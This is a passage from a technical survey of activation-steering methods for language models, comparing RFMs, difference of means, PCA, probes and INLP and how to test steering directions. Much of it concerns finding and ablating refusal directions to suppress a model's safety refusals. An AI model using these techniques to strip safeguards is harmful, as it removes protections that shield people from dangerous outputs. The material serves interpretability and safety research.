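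The steered models answered English questions in Spanish or Mandarin, rewrote Python programs in JavaScript, wrote in Shakespearean style, leaned towards one political party, or took "Newton" to mean the American football player instead of the physicist. Beaglehole and colleagues checked 15 of the JavaScript programs that GPT-4o had given full marks, and 14 ran and passed at least five test cases. Adding the vectors for two concepts could produce both at once, such as dishonest answers in verse.

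An RFM can also learn from labels that aren't yes or no. In one experiment, the researchers trained an RFM to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from activations. As they varied the strength of the push, the model's own reviews of 100 items shifted gradually from very negative to very positive. A difference of means could use such labels only after they were split into two groups.

*Science* published a later version of the study in February 2026, which tested the method on 512 concepts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the five classes as fears, experts, moods, fondness for places, and personas, with examples including a fear of buttons and the mathematician Ada Lovelace. For each concept, the RFM was trained on about 100 prompts that expressed it and 100 that did not. According to UC San Diego's *A New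 Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding the vectors and steering with them took less than a minute per concept on one data-centre processor. The researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer, but could not test closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the 512-concept test and found that the choice of token mattered more than almost anything else. The study in *Science* had used activations from the marker that closes the header of the assistant's turn. There, RFM directions averaged 49.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, with scores ranging from 10.3% for fears to 99.0% for moods. When the activations came from the marker that opens the same header, a couple of tokens earlier, the score for fears rose to 74.5% and the score for moods fell to 72.5%, with the same prompts, labels and algorithm.

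A concept may therefore seem impossible to steer only because its activations were read from the wrong token. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token that attended most to the part of the prompt that introduced the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage. This raised the score to 78.2%. Difference-of-means vectors improved about as much with the better tokens but stayed a few points behind.

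They then replaced the label of 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. An instruction is more relevant to some statements than others. For example, a fear of snakes is relevant to a question about one's greatest fear but hardly to one about the colour of the sky, and a yes-or-no label treats the two alike. With graded labels, the score reached 94.8%. However, graded labels lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 83.0% to 72.5% until the researchers tripled the training data.

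To calculate these percentages, the researchers asked each steered model five questions per concept and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer expressed the concept. For each question, they kept the best result across six or more steering strengths, then averaged these results. A score of 49.3% means that some strength worked for about half of the questions, which is a more generous test than requiring one strength to work for all of them. The score also doesn't measure what else the steering changed.

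### What a classifier's gradients leave open

An RFM finds directions that help to predict a label from activations, but the language model may use other directions to produce the behaviour. Winninger describes the eigenvectors as the directions along which "the predictor (and therefore the refusal decision) varies most rapidly". The claim about the refusal decision does not follow, because the predictor is a separate function, fitted afterwards to labels that mark prompts as harmful or harmless, and the calculation does not use the model's decision to refuse. Winninger acknowledges elsewhere that it is unclear what the subspace represents.

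In the earlier toy model, where topic predicts the labels but has no effect on refusal, an RFM would put most of its weight on the topic coordinate, and each further round would tend to increase that weight. Using a nonlinear classifier instead of a linear one therefore does not reduce the risk of finding a direction that has no effect on refusal.

Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a drawing of two elongated clouds of points. A straight line separates the clouds, but the direction that distinguishes them is quite different from the direction that would shift one onto the other. They point out that Mandarin is trivial to distinguish from English by its characters, so there was no reason to expect that a vector learned from this distinction would make a model translate. The vector did make the model translate, and they call the link between detection and steering an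 open question. The evidence for control comes from steering experiments with the leading eigenvectors, so it doesn't extend to the second or third eigenvector of the same matrix.

For behaviours with a differentiable score, there is a quick test before any steering. Let $C$ be the AGOP matrix of the model's own behaviour score, with largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, and let $v$ be a direction from an RFM. The ratio

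$$\frac{v^{\top}Cv}{\lambda_1}$$

compares how steeply the behaviour changes along $v$ with the steepest direction there is. In the toy model it is 0.0001 for the linear probe's direction and 1 for the direction that controls refusal. A low ratio is a reason to suspect that $v$ only accompanies the behaviour, though a saturated score could also lower it.

With few examples, the gradients may not even describe the concept. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study classifiers trained on too few points to trace out any underlying surface. They prove that, under a limit on the size of its slopes and offsets, the classifier that best fits such data changes at each training point only along the direction of that point itself. Its AGOP matrix would then be

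$$\frac1n\sum_i c_i^2\,h_ih_i^{\top},$$

a weighted average of outer products of the activations. The leading eigenvectors would mostly show where the activations lie, much as PCA does.

RFMs are not exactly of this kind, because their gradients start from differences between activations. Walker and colleagues modified RFMs to bring them closer to it, which made them more robust to small adversarial changes in tabular data, but they did not test activations. Still, a few hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions are sparse. An experimenter can check for the problem by splitting the prompts in half, running the RFM on each half, and measuring the distance between the two subspaces, since directions specific to individual prompts will not appear in both.

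## Comparison with difference of means, PCA and linear probes

A difference of means, PCA and a linear probe each compute a direction from stored activations, with no backward pass through the language model. They estimate different quantities, so their directions can be almost perpendicular even with unlimited data.

### Four directions from the same two classes

Take activations with two coordinates and two equally common classes, harmful and harmless prompts. The class means differ by $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$. Within each class the activations follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix

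$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

so the standard deviation is 2 along $h_1$ and 0.5 along $h_2$. As in the earlier toy model, the refusal score is $f(h) = h_1$ and later layers ignore $h_2$.

The optimal probe divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, which gives $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (0.25, 4)$. PCA uses the covariance of all the activations together, which is the noise within the classes plus a term for the gap between their means:

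$$\Sigma + \tfrac14\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}4.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Method | Unit direction | Prompts sorted correctly | Change in $f$ per unit added | Shift in $h_2$ when $f$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 69% | 0.71 | 2 standard deviations |
| Optimal linear probe | (0.06, 1.00) | 85% | 0.06 | 32 standard deviations |
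| PCA | (1.00, 0.07) | 61% | 1.00 | 0.13 standard deviations |
| Gradient of $f$ | (1, 0) | 60% | 1.00 | none |

The difference of means is the shift that moves one class onto the other. The probe gives the best direction for sorting prompts, and PCA gives the direction in which activations vary most. Only the gradient depends on $f$. Steering along the probe direction until the score rose by 1 would move $h_2$ by 16, far outside the range of ordinary activations.

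PCA's direction is within four degrees of the gradient, but only because the coordinate that controls refusal has the larger variance. If we swap the two variances, PCA returns (0.07, 1.00), which is nearly useless for control, and the probe returns (1.00, 0.06), which is nearly perfect. The difference of means and the gradient stay the same.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) examines the activation shifts that alignment training causes in three chat models. The top singular vector of these shifts had a cosine of only 0.18–0.39 with the difference-of-means refusal direction, because it mostly captured a shift common to all prompts. Subtracting the common shift raised the cosine to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

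The results of PCA also depend on which vectors go into it. Some researchers apply it to differences between paired positive and negative examples. Without centring, the first component is then the leading eigenvector of a matrix proportional to $2\Sigma + \Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{\top}$. In the example, this eigenvector is (0.99, 0.13), still close to the noisy axis. If the standard deviations were ten times smaller, it would be (0.72, 0.69), almost the direction of the difference of means. PCA on paired differences therefore gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the classes are far apart relative to the noise.

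### Why a difference of means is hard to beat

For a score that is linear in the activation, $f(h) = q^{\top}h$, adding the difference of means has a predictable effect:

$$f(h + \Delta\mu) - f(h) = q^{\top}\Delta\mu = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{harmless}] .$$

The push raises the score by exactly the average gap between the classes, regardless of which coordinates the model uses or how noisy they are. Ablating the direction removes the gap, because the two class means then coincide. An experimenter can get both results without knowing $q$, provided the two groups of prompts differ in the behaviour.

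A probe has no such guarantee. In the example, ablating its direction leaves 93% of the gap in refusal scores. When the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, a probe can even point the wrong way. Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.9, and the means differ by (0.5, 1). The optimal probe direction is then (−0.59, 0.81), with a negative weight on $h_1$ because subtracting $h_1$ cancels much of the noise in $h_2$. Pushing towards "harmful" along this direction would lower the refusal score, even though harmful prompts have higher scores.

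The guarantee is exact only for linear scores, and the layers after the activation are not linear. It also does not cover efficiency. In the example, half of the push's squared length goes into a coordinate that has no effect.

### When the AGOP matrix can add a direction

Let a linear predictor be $\hat f(h) = w^{\top}h + b$. Its gradient is $w$ at every input, so over any $n$ activations

$$C = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\hat f(h_i)\,\nabla\hat f(h_i)^{\top} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} ww^{\top} = ww^{\top}.$$

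The matrix $C$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, because $Cw = \lVert w\rVert^2 w$ and $Cu = 0$ for any vector $u$ perpendicular to $w$. The corresponding eigenvector is the probe direction $w$. Turning the output into a probability multiplies each gradient by a positive number, which changes the eigenvalue but not the direction. A linear probe for several classes has one weight vector per class, and the sum of their AGOP matrices is $\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}$. This sum can have several nonzero eigenvalues, but they also depend only on the weights.

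A nonlinear classifier doesn't help in the Gaussian example either. When two normal classes share a covariance matrix, the true probability of "harmful" is $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$ with $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. An RFM that learned this probability perfectly would have an AGOP matrix proportional to $ww^{\top}$ and would return the direction (0.06, 1.00), as the probe does. Getting (1, 0) requires differentiating the language model's own score.

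The AGOP matrix of a classifier adds something when the classes differ in more than their means. Add a third coordinate with mean 0 in both classes, but with variance 4 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. The true log-odds are now

$$0.25h_1 + 4h_2 + 0.375h_3^2 + \text{constant},$$

with gradient $(0.25,\, 4,\, 0.75h_3)$. A difference of means and a linear probe both give $h_3$ no weight. The AGOP matrix of the log-odds has eigenvalues of 16.1 along the probe direction and 1.4 along the $h_3$ axis, so it recovers the missing direction. Whether $h_3$ affects refusal is a separate question.

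### AxBench and the gap between detecting and steering

AxBench, from January 2025, was the first large comparison of these methods. Difference of means and linear probes detected concepts equally well but performed very differently at steering. Wu and colleagues gave each method 144 short texts per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

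| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Steering vector trained on target texts | 0.912 | 0.026 |

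Choosing a sparse-autoencoder feature for its accuracy at detecting a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 uses backward passes through the model to train one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It steered more than twice as well as a difference of means. Training through the model was not enough by itself, since a vector trained only to increase the probability of the target texts had the lowest steering score.

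A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on AxBench concept detection, so the concepts were largely recognisable from vocabulary. A deceptive answer may contain no telltale words, so a good AxBench detection score is weak evidence that a method can detect deception.

AxBench did not include RFMs. It also predates the work below on token choice and variable steering strength, both of which have changed results more than choosing between a difference of means and a probe usually does.

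### Five methods on 512 concepts

In February 2026, Davarmanesh and colleagues gave RFMs and four simpler methods the same activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Each concept had 400 statements, half of them with an instruction that evoked the concept. PCA was run on paired differences. As before, the score is the share of questions on which at least one steering strength produced the concept. Labels were yes-or-no throughout.

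| Method | Token closing the assistant header | Token opening it | Tokens chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 49.4% | 74.4% |
| PCA on differences | 40.9% | 49.1% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 55.1% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 34.2% | 50.8% |

PCA scores within about a point of the difference of means in every column, as expected if the classes are far apart. RFMs score highest in every column, but at the header's other two tokens a logistic or linear regression did slightly better. With tokens chosen by attention, nearly all of the RFMs' lead over the difference of means comes from one of the five kinds of concept, academic experts, where RFMs scored 78.6% and the difference of means 61.0%. On fears, the difference of means scored higher, at 75.6% to 72.7%.

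The labels mattered more than the choice of predictor. When Davarmanesh and colleagues switched to the graded labels described earlier, linear regression's score rose from 50.8% to 83.5%. That is higher than an RFM scored with yes-or-no labels, though RFMs still did better than linear regression when both used graded labels. Part of the RFMs' practical advantage over a difference of means therefore comes from their ability to use more informative labels, which linear regression can also use.

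### Fixed and variable steering strength

The steering strength used in a comparison can determine which direction appears better. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that, under difference-of-means steering in a simplified language model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. Tokens that express the concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens, and the position of each peak depends on the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. Testing two directions at the same strength can therefore favour whichever is nearer its peak, and no single strength suits every prompt.

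Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + (c^{\top}h + b)\,d .$$

Here $d$ is a direction from any of the usual methods, while $c$ and $b$ are learned separately at each layer. The vector $c$ determines how much steering to apply in each context, and $d$ determines the direction of the change, so a single vector doesn't have to do both. Because $c^{\top}h + b$ can be negative, steering can push along $d$ on some inputs and against it on others, which a function like $x_1x_2$ requires.

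The comparison covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and refusing toxic requests. Hsu and colleagues found each direction using 50 to 200 labelled prompts. They then used ten prompts with target replies either to choose a fixed strength or to learn $c$ and $b$. They tested on 50 new prompts per task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Direction | Strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
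|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Logistic probe | Fixed | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Difference of means | Fixed | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Random | Fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| RFM | Variable | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Logistic probe | Variable | 58.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Difference of means | Variable | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 |
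| Random | Variable | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

At a fixed strength, RFMs were the worst of the three methods on three of the four models and were not the best on the fourth. With 550 test prompts per model, each average has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The result is still notable because three of the four researchers helped to develop RFMs. Logistic probes steered as well as differences of means, whereas in AxBench they steered poorly. The two studies used different tasks, labels and token positions, so probes do not always steer as poorly as they did in AxBench.

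With a variable strength, RFMs led on three models and tied on the smallest. But this test is a weaker measure of the direction itself, because much of the performance evidently comes from the learned vector $c$ and the use of many layers. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a random direction with a learned strength reached 72.4%, above every extracted direction at a fixed strength. A fixed strength separates the extracted directions from random ones far more clearly.

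Varying the steering strength raised the average success of RFM directions at suppressing refusals from 62% to 80%. It did not help when making a model refuse toxic requests, where success was 95% at a fixed strength and 94.5% at a variable one. An experimenter could therefore underestimate how much a direction controls refusal by testing it at only one strength and only for either suppressing or inducing refusals.

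Hsu and colleagues also used the directions as detectors by projecting activations onto them. In Llama 3.1 8B, RFM directions averaged 95% accuracy over all layers, compared with 67% for random directions. At the best layer for each task, however, random directions reached 90%. A detector's accuracy at its best layer is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction is better than a random one.

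Variable steering also compared well with fine-tuning, which had beaten most steering methods in AxBench. On ten of the tasks, variable steering was more accurate than LoRA and ReFT, which train small additions to a model, in three of the four models. LoRA and ReFT were both more accurate in the smallest model. The fine-tuning methods had only ten training examples in this comparison, and steering also used the labelled prompts.

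### Removing many probe directions

A single linear probe finds one direction, but repeating it can yield a subspace. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations and keep its unit weight vector $w_1$.
2. Remove the component along $w_1$ from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the remainder, keep its direction $w_2$, and continue until classification is no better than chance.

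INLP produces a set of perpendicular directions, in the order it finds them. In the Gaussian example, a classifier can still sort 59% of prompts correctly after INLP removes the first direction, so INLP runs a second round and deletes the whole plane. Ablating the difference-of-means direction gives both classes the same mean in one step, after which no linear classifier can separate them.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared INLP with a difference of means on refusal in five open-weight chat models. They used the INLP subspace for nullspace projection, which removes an activation's components in the subspace, and for counterfactual flipping, which moves the activation to the opposite class. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-of-means direction, but nullspace projection was consistently weaker. Flipping with only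 the leading directions kept most of the effect and left the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, near normal.

Nullspace projection put activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, whereas flipping put them inside the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. A simpler possible explanation is that moving an activation part of the way to the other cluster changes behaviour less than moving it all the way. Comparing the two interventions at equal distances would help distinguish these explanations.

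INLP may also remove more than it should. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, treat it as established that INLP introduces random modifications. They propose two replacements, projecting out the difference of means or using least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which takes the covariance of the activations into account. For two classes and activations centred on zero, LEACE amounts to

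$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

The probe direction $w$ determines how much to remove, and the difference of means determines the direction of the change. In the Gaussian example, this change has a mean squared size of 0.97, compared with 2.63 for ordinary ablation of the difference of means, although both remove all the linear information about the class. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are identical when the activations' covariance is the identity matrix, so any difference between them comes from unequal or correlated noise.

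### Individual neurons

Neurons provide directions that need no fitting. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so this vector already acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which weakens one reason for training autoencoders.

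*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) compared neurons with trained tools in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and Jacobian-lens readings. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Labels therefore helped more with detection than with steering, which is another reason not to choose a control direction by its detection accuracy.

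### What each method needs

A direction is causal by construction if the calculation used to find it measures what happens when the activation changes. The gradient of the model's own score does this for small changes, but larger changes still need a steering test. In the table, "backward passes" means backward passes through the language model, and the amounts of data are those in the studies above unless stated otherwise.

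| Method | Labels | Contrast pairs | Backward passes | Data | Directions returned | Causal by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two groups | Not needed | None | 50–400 examples | 1 | No |
| PCA on activations | One group, or none except to set the sign | Not needed | None | 72 positive examples | As many as wanted, up to the rank of the data | No |
| PCA on differences | Two groups | Yes, but random pairing works | None | 400 examples | As many as wanted, up to the rank of the data | No |
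| Linear probe | Two groups; graded with linear regression | Not needed | None | 50–400 examples | 1 per output | No |
| INLP | Two groups | Not needed | None | Same examples in every round | 1 per round | No |
| RFM | Two groups or graded | Not needed | None | 50–400 examples | Several | No |
| ReFT-r1 | Two groups, with target texts | Not needed | Many, during training | 144 examples | 1 | Only for the target texts |
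| Individual neurons | None | Not needed | Only for Jacobian-lens readings | Passages that activate each neuron | 1 per neuron | No |
| Gradients of the model's own score | None, but a behaviour score | Not needed | 1 per prompt, or 1 per sampled reply | About 170–830 prompts for ten directions at $d = 4{,}096$, by the earlier rule | Several | Yes, for small changes in that score |

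## Choosing the number of directions and testing their control

An AGOP matrix has as many eigenvectors as the activation has coordinates, so an experimenter has to decide how many to keep. The eigenvalues can help in choosing this number, $k$, but only interventions on the model can show whether those $k$ directions control the behaviour.

### What the eigenvalues suggest

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rest are zero. Four common rules give four different answers.

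| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Gaps of 7, 2, 0.5 and 0 | $k = 1$ |
| Stable rank | $15/10$ | 1.5 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$ with $p_i = \lambda_i/15$ | 2.7 |
| 90% of the total | Running totals of 67%, 87% and 93% | $k = 3$ |

The gap rule comes from Constantine and Gleich, who plot each eigenvalue with its range over 100 to 10,000 bootstrap samples and keep the directions above the largest gap. They prefer this to a percentage threshold because a subspace is easiest to estimate at a wide gap. If the sampling error is 2% of the largest eigenvalue, the earlier angle formula guarantees that the estimated subspace is within 7 degrees of the true one for $k = 1$ and within 24 degrees for $k = 2$, but it gives no guarantee for $k = 3$. If no gap is visible, there may be no small active subspace.

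The stable rank is easy to miscalculate. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) defines it with squared singular values, so 1.5 is the stable rank of the gradient matrix $G$. Applying the definition to $C$ would square the eigenvalues again and give 1.1.

A low stable rank also doesn't mean only a few directions matter. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however many directions there are. Removing a direction can even raise the stable rank. Without the eigenvalue of 10, the example's stable rank is $5/3$. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix can change its stable rank drastically, so the stable rank depends on the units of the coordinates. A stable rank of 1.5 is a reason to test one and two directions before testing twenty.

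Since the rules give different values of $k$, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with several values. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares how fine-tuning and reward training move a model's activations. It uses the 90% rule for PCA, then checks the conclusions with $k = 1$, $k = 3$ and other thresholds.

### Agreement between resampled subspaces

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between two such vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If $V$ and $V'$ have orthonormal columns that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $V^{\top}V'$.

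Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees. The distance measure from earlier is the sine of the largest angle, so it is 1 here, the same as for two planes that share nothing. The average squared cosine is 0.5, which reflects the one shared direction out of two, so every angle is worth reporting.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026), on steering models towards particular languages, measures stability with the average squared cosine. It recomputes the subspace on bootstrap samples and takes the median over all pairs of samples $b$ and $b'$:

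$$\mathrm{median}_{b \ne b'}\; \frac{\mathrm{trace}(P_bP_{b'})}{k},$$

where $P_b = V_bV_b^{\top}$ is the projection onto the subspace from sample $b$. The value is 1 for identical subspaces. The rule for choosing $k$ combines a stability criterion with a minimum eigenvalue gap and an upper limit on $k$.

For two random subspaces, the average squared cosine is about $k/d$, or 0.001 for five directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore far above chance, but it still means the two samples found mostly different directions. Bootstrapping also measures only sampling noise. If every harmful prompt in the set is about hacking, each sample may return the same hacking direction.

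### Why a steep direction may have little effect

Each eigenvalue of the behaviour score's AGOP matrix is the mean squared slope of the score along one direction. The effect of an intervention also depends on how far it moves the activation, and ablation moves it only by the component already there. Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 10, and so a typical slope of about 3.2, but activations have a component of only 0.1 along it. Ablating it changes the score by about 0.3. Ablating a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and so a typical slope of about 0.7, changes the score by about 3.5 if the component is 5. A large eigenvalue may not mean a large steering effect either, because slopes can have opposite signs on different prompts and cancel on average, or flatten out after a short distance.

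Eigenvalues from a classifier don't measure the model's behaviour. Winninger found no clear relationship between the eigenvalues of an RFM and the effects of its directions. To limit damage to the model, that experiment removed only a fraction $\lambda_i/\lambda_1$ of the component along each direction. With the eigenvalues above, it would remove all of the component along the first direction, but only 30% along the second and 10% along the third. This makes it harder to tell how many directions matter, because a weak effect could mean either that the direction is unimportant or that too little of its component was removed.

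Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied directions to which a model's output is extremely sensitive. They found these directions using the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on a target word with respect to the steering vector. Unlike the AGOP matrix of a behaviour score, this matrix has a main term that measures how much a push disturbs the next-word predictions in any way, like the matrix $F$ in the discussion of side effects. They took the 15 most sensitive directions, projected a difference of means onto them and steered along the result. In each of the 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the unwanted word ended up more probable than the wanted one on 53–100% of test prompts.

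Azizi and colleagues conclude that these directions reverse the intended behaviour. However, their measure does not subtract the unsteered model's preference, and random directions scored 60–86% in most conditions, which weakens the evidence for a reversal. In a more convincing second experiment, removing the sensitive component, which is only about 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length, improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. On one task, removing five directions helped most and removing 25 helped less, so $k$ also matters when cleaning a steering vector.

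### Adding and removing the directions

If a subspace controls a behaviour, adding its directions should produce the behaviour on prompts where it is normally absent, and ablating them should remove the behaviour on prompts that normally trigger it. If only addition works, the model probably has another way to produce the behaviour. If only ablation works, the behaviour may also depend on something outside the subspace, or the ablation may have damaged the model.

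*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, from October 2026, turns these tests into a definition of how many directions a behaviour needs. Let $M(r)$ be 1 if reply $r$ shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and let $Q(r)$ be 1 if the reply is coherent and 0 if not. With $n$ replies in each test, the steerability scores are

$$S_{\text{add}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(r_i)\,Q(r_i), \qquad S_{\text{abl}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1-M(r_i)\right)Q(r_i).$$

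Suppose that after ablation 40 of 50 replies no longer refuse, but 15 of those 40 are gibberish. A plain count gives 80% success, while the steerability score is 50% because it counts only the 25 coherent replies.

The steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions $t$ that reliably controls the behaviour. Two conditions identify it, and both apply to addition and ablation:

- **Monotonic improvement:** $S(k+1) \ge S(k)$ for $1 \le k < t$.
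- **Saturation:** $S(k) \approx S(t)$ for $k \ge t$.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found the expected pattern in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, although they used a different intervention. They gave a small Qwen model sentences in which a cup was one colour in reality and another in a painting. They then trained a subspace so that swapping in its component from another prompt would switch the model to the painting's colour. The switch succeeded on 88% of new items with one direction, 97% with two, and 100% with four, eight or sixteen. The subspace would therefore need three or four dimensions.

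The definition leaves the experimenter to choose a tolerance for "≈" and a minimum score for reliable control. Without a minimum, a subspace that scores zero at every $k$ satisfies both inequalities. The refusal study used 50 prompts per test with three replies to each, so a score near 80% could have a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, and a rise of 5 points from one $k$ to the next may be noise. The number of directions chosen also depends on how the experimenter found them, since another method might achieve the same control with fewer.

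The study obtained some of its directions by clustering. Because cluster centres are not perpendicular, its ablation subtracts $V(V^{\top}V)^{\dagger}V^{\top}h$, where $\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, instead of the usual $VV^{\top}h$.

### Controls and the errors they prevent

Comparison with **random subspaces of equal dimension** shows whether a direction is special or almost any direction would work as well. In the experiment with the painted cup, additive steering along a difference of means switched the answer 48% of the time. Steele and colleagues then tried 20 random directions of the same length, each with the same search for the best strength. Their success rates ranged from 16% to 58%, with a mean of 40%, so the difference of means was no better than chance. In a separate check with single random directions, the rate varied from 2% to 57%, so an experimenter who tried only one could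 have concluded either that the difference of means was special or that it was not.

Random directions are not always so effective. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found that random planes had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. For ablation, a random direction can be too weak a control, because it removes on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional activation, while a direction computed from activations may remove far more. Winninger ablated up to ten random directions without changing refusal in the larger Qwen 3 models, though the share of harmful prompts that the smallest model answered rose from 22% to 45%. A stricter control would draw random directions from the leading principal components, so that they remove about as much as the computed direction.

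**Matched intervention strength** keeps an experimenter from attributing an effect to a subspace when it comes from a larger intervention. Adding five perpendicular directions, each at strength $\alpha$, moves the activation by $\sqrt5\,\alpha$, about 2.2 times as far as adding one. Comparing one direction with five at the same $\alpha$ therefore favours the five. The comparison should match the total length of the added vectors or, better, how much they disturb the model on neutral text. It should also match tuning effort. When Hsu and colleagues let the strength depend on the context, they steered effectively even along a single coordinate of the activation in each block.

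**Held-out prompts from other sources** help experimenters avoid mistaking a feature of the dataset for the behaviour. Winninger's linear probes were nearly perfect on mostly English benchmarks but much less accurate on a multilingual set. That set also paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as a request to steal credit card data with a request to secure it. New prompts from the same benchmarks would not have revealed this weakness.

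Steele and colleagues tested whether a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, also worked on others, such as beliefs and memories. They reported the result as

$$\frac{\text{success on other kinds} - \text{success of random subspaces}}{\text{success on the training kind} - \text{success of random subspaces}},$$

which is 0 for no better than random and 1 for perfect transfer. They set a threshold of 0.7 in advance, and three models scored between 0.71 and 0.89. The same ratio would suit a refusal subspace found with one source of prompts and tested on another.

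**General capability benchmarks** show whether an intervention has damaged the model beyond suppressing the target behaviour. Several are needed because damage may appear on only some of them. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks after a standard refusal ablation. Its accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on school science questions and rose by 3.6 on graduate-level ones, but it fell by 8.0 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. They report no significant differences between ablation methods, but showing that the methods are harmless would require a comparison with the unmodified model.

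Steerability scores can't replace these benchmarks. In the refusal study, the judge must not mark a reply as invalid just because it is wrong or unhelpful, so a model could lose much of its knowledge and still score well.

**Using more than one judge** prevents a scoring error from being mistaken for a change in behaviour. Keyword searches can misclassify replies for the same reasons as first-token scores. Azizi and colleagues measured the refusal rate of the same unsteered Mistral model in two ways. Keyword searches, with a text classifier for unclear cases, gave 12%, while a language model judge gave 52%. That difference is larger than many steering effects in the literature.

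Language-model judges disagree as well. Winninger's two judges agreed on 84% of replies, and the paper reports both scores as a range. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the judges are, because two judges that each marked 80% of replies as refusals at random would still agree on 68%. The refusal study used a single judge. Checking a sample by hand helps, though people also disagree about replies that agree to a harmful request but offer nothing useful.

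### Choosing a layer and a direction

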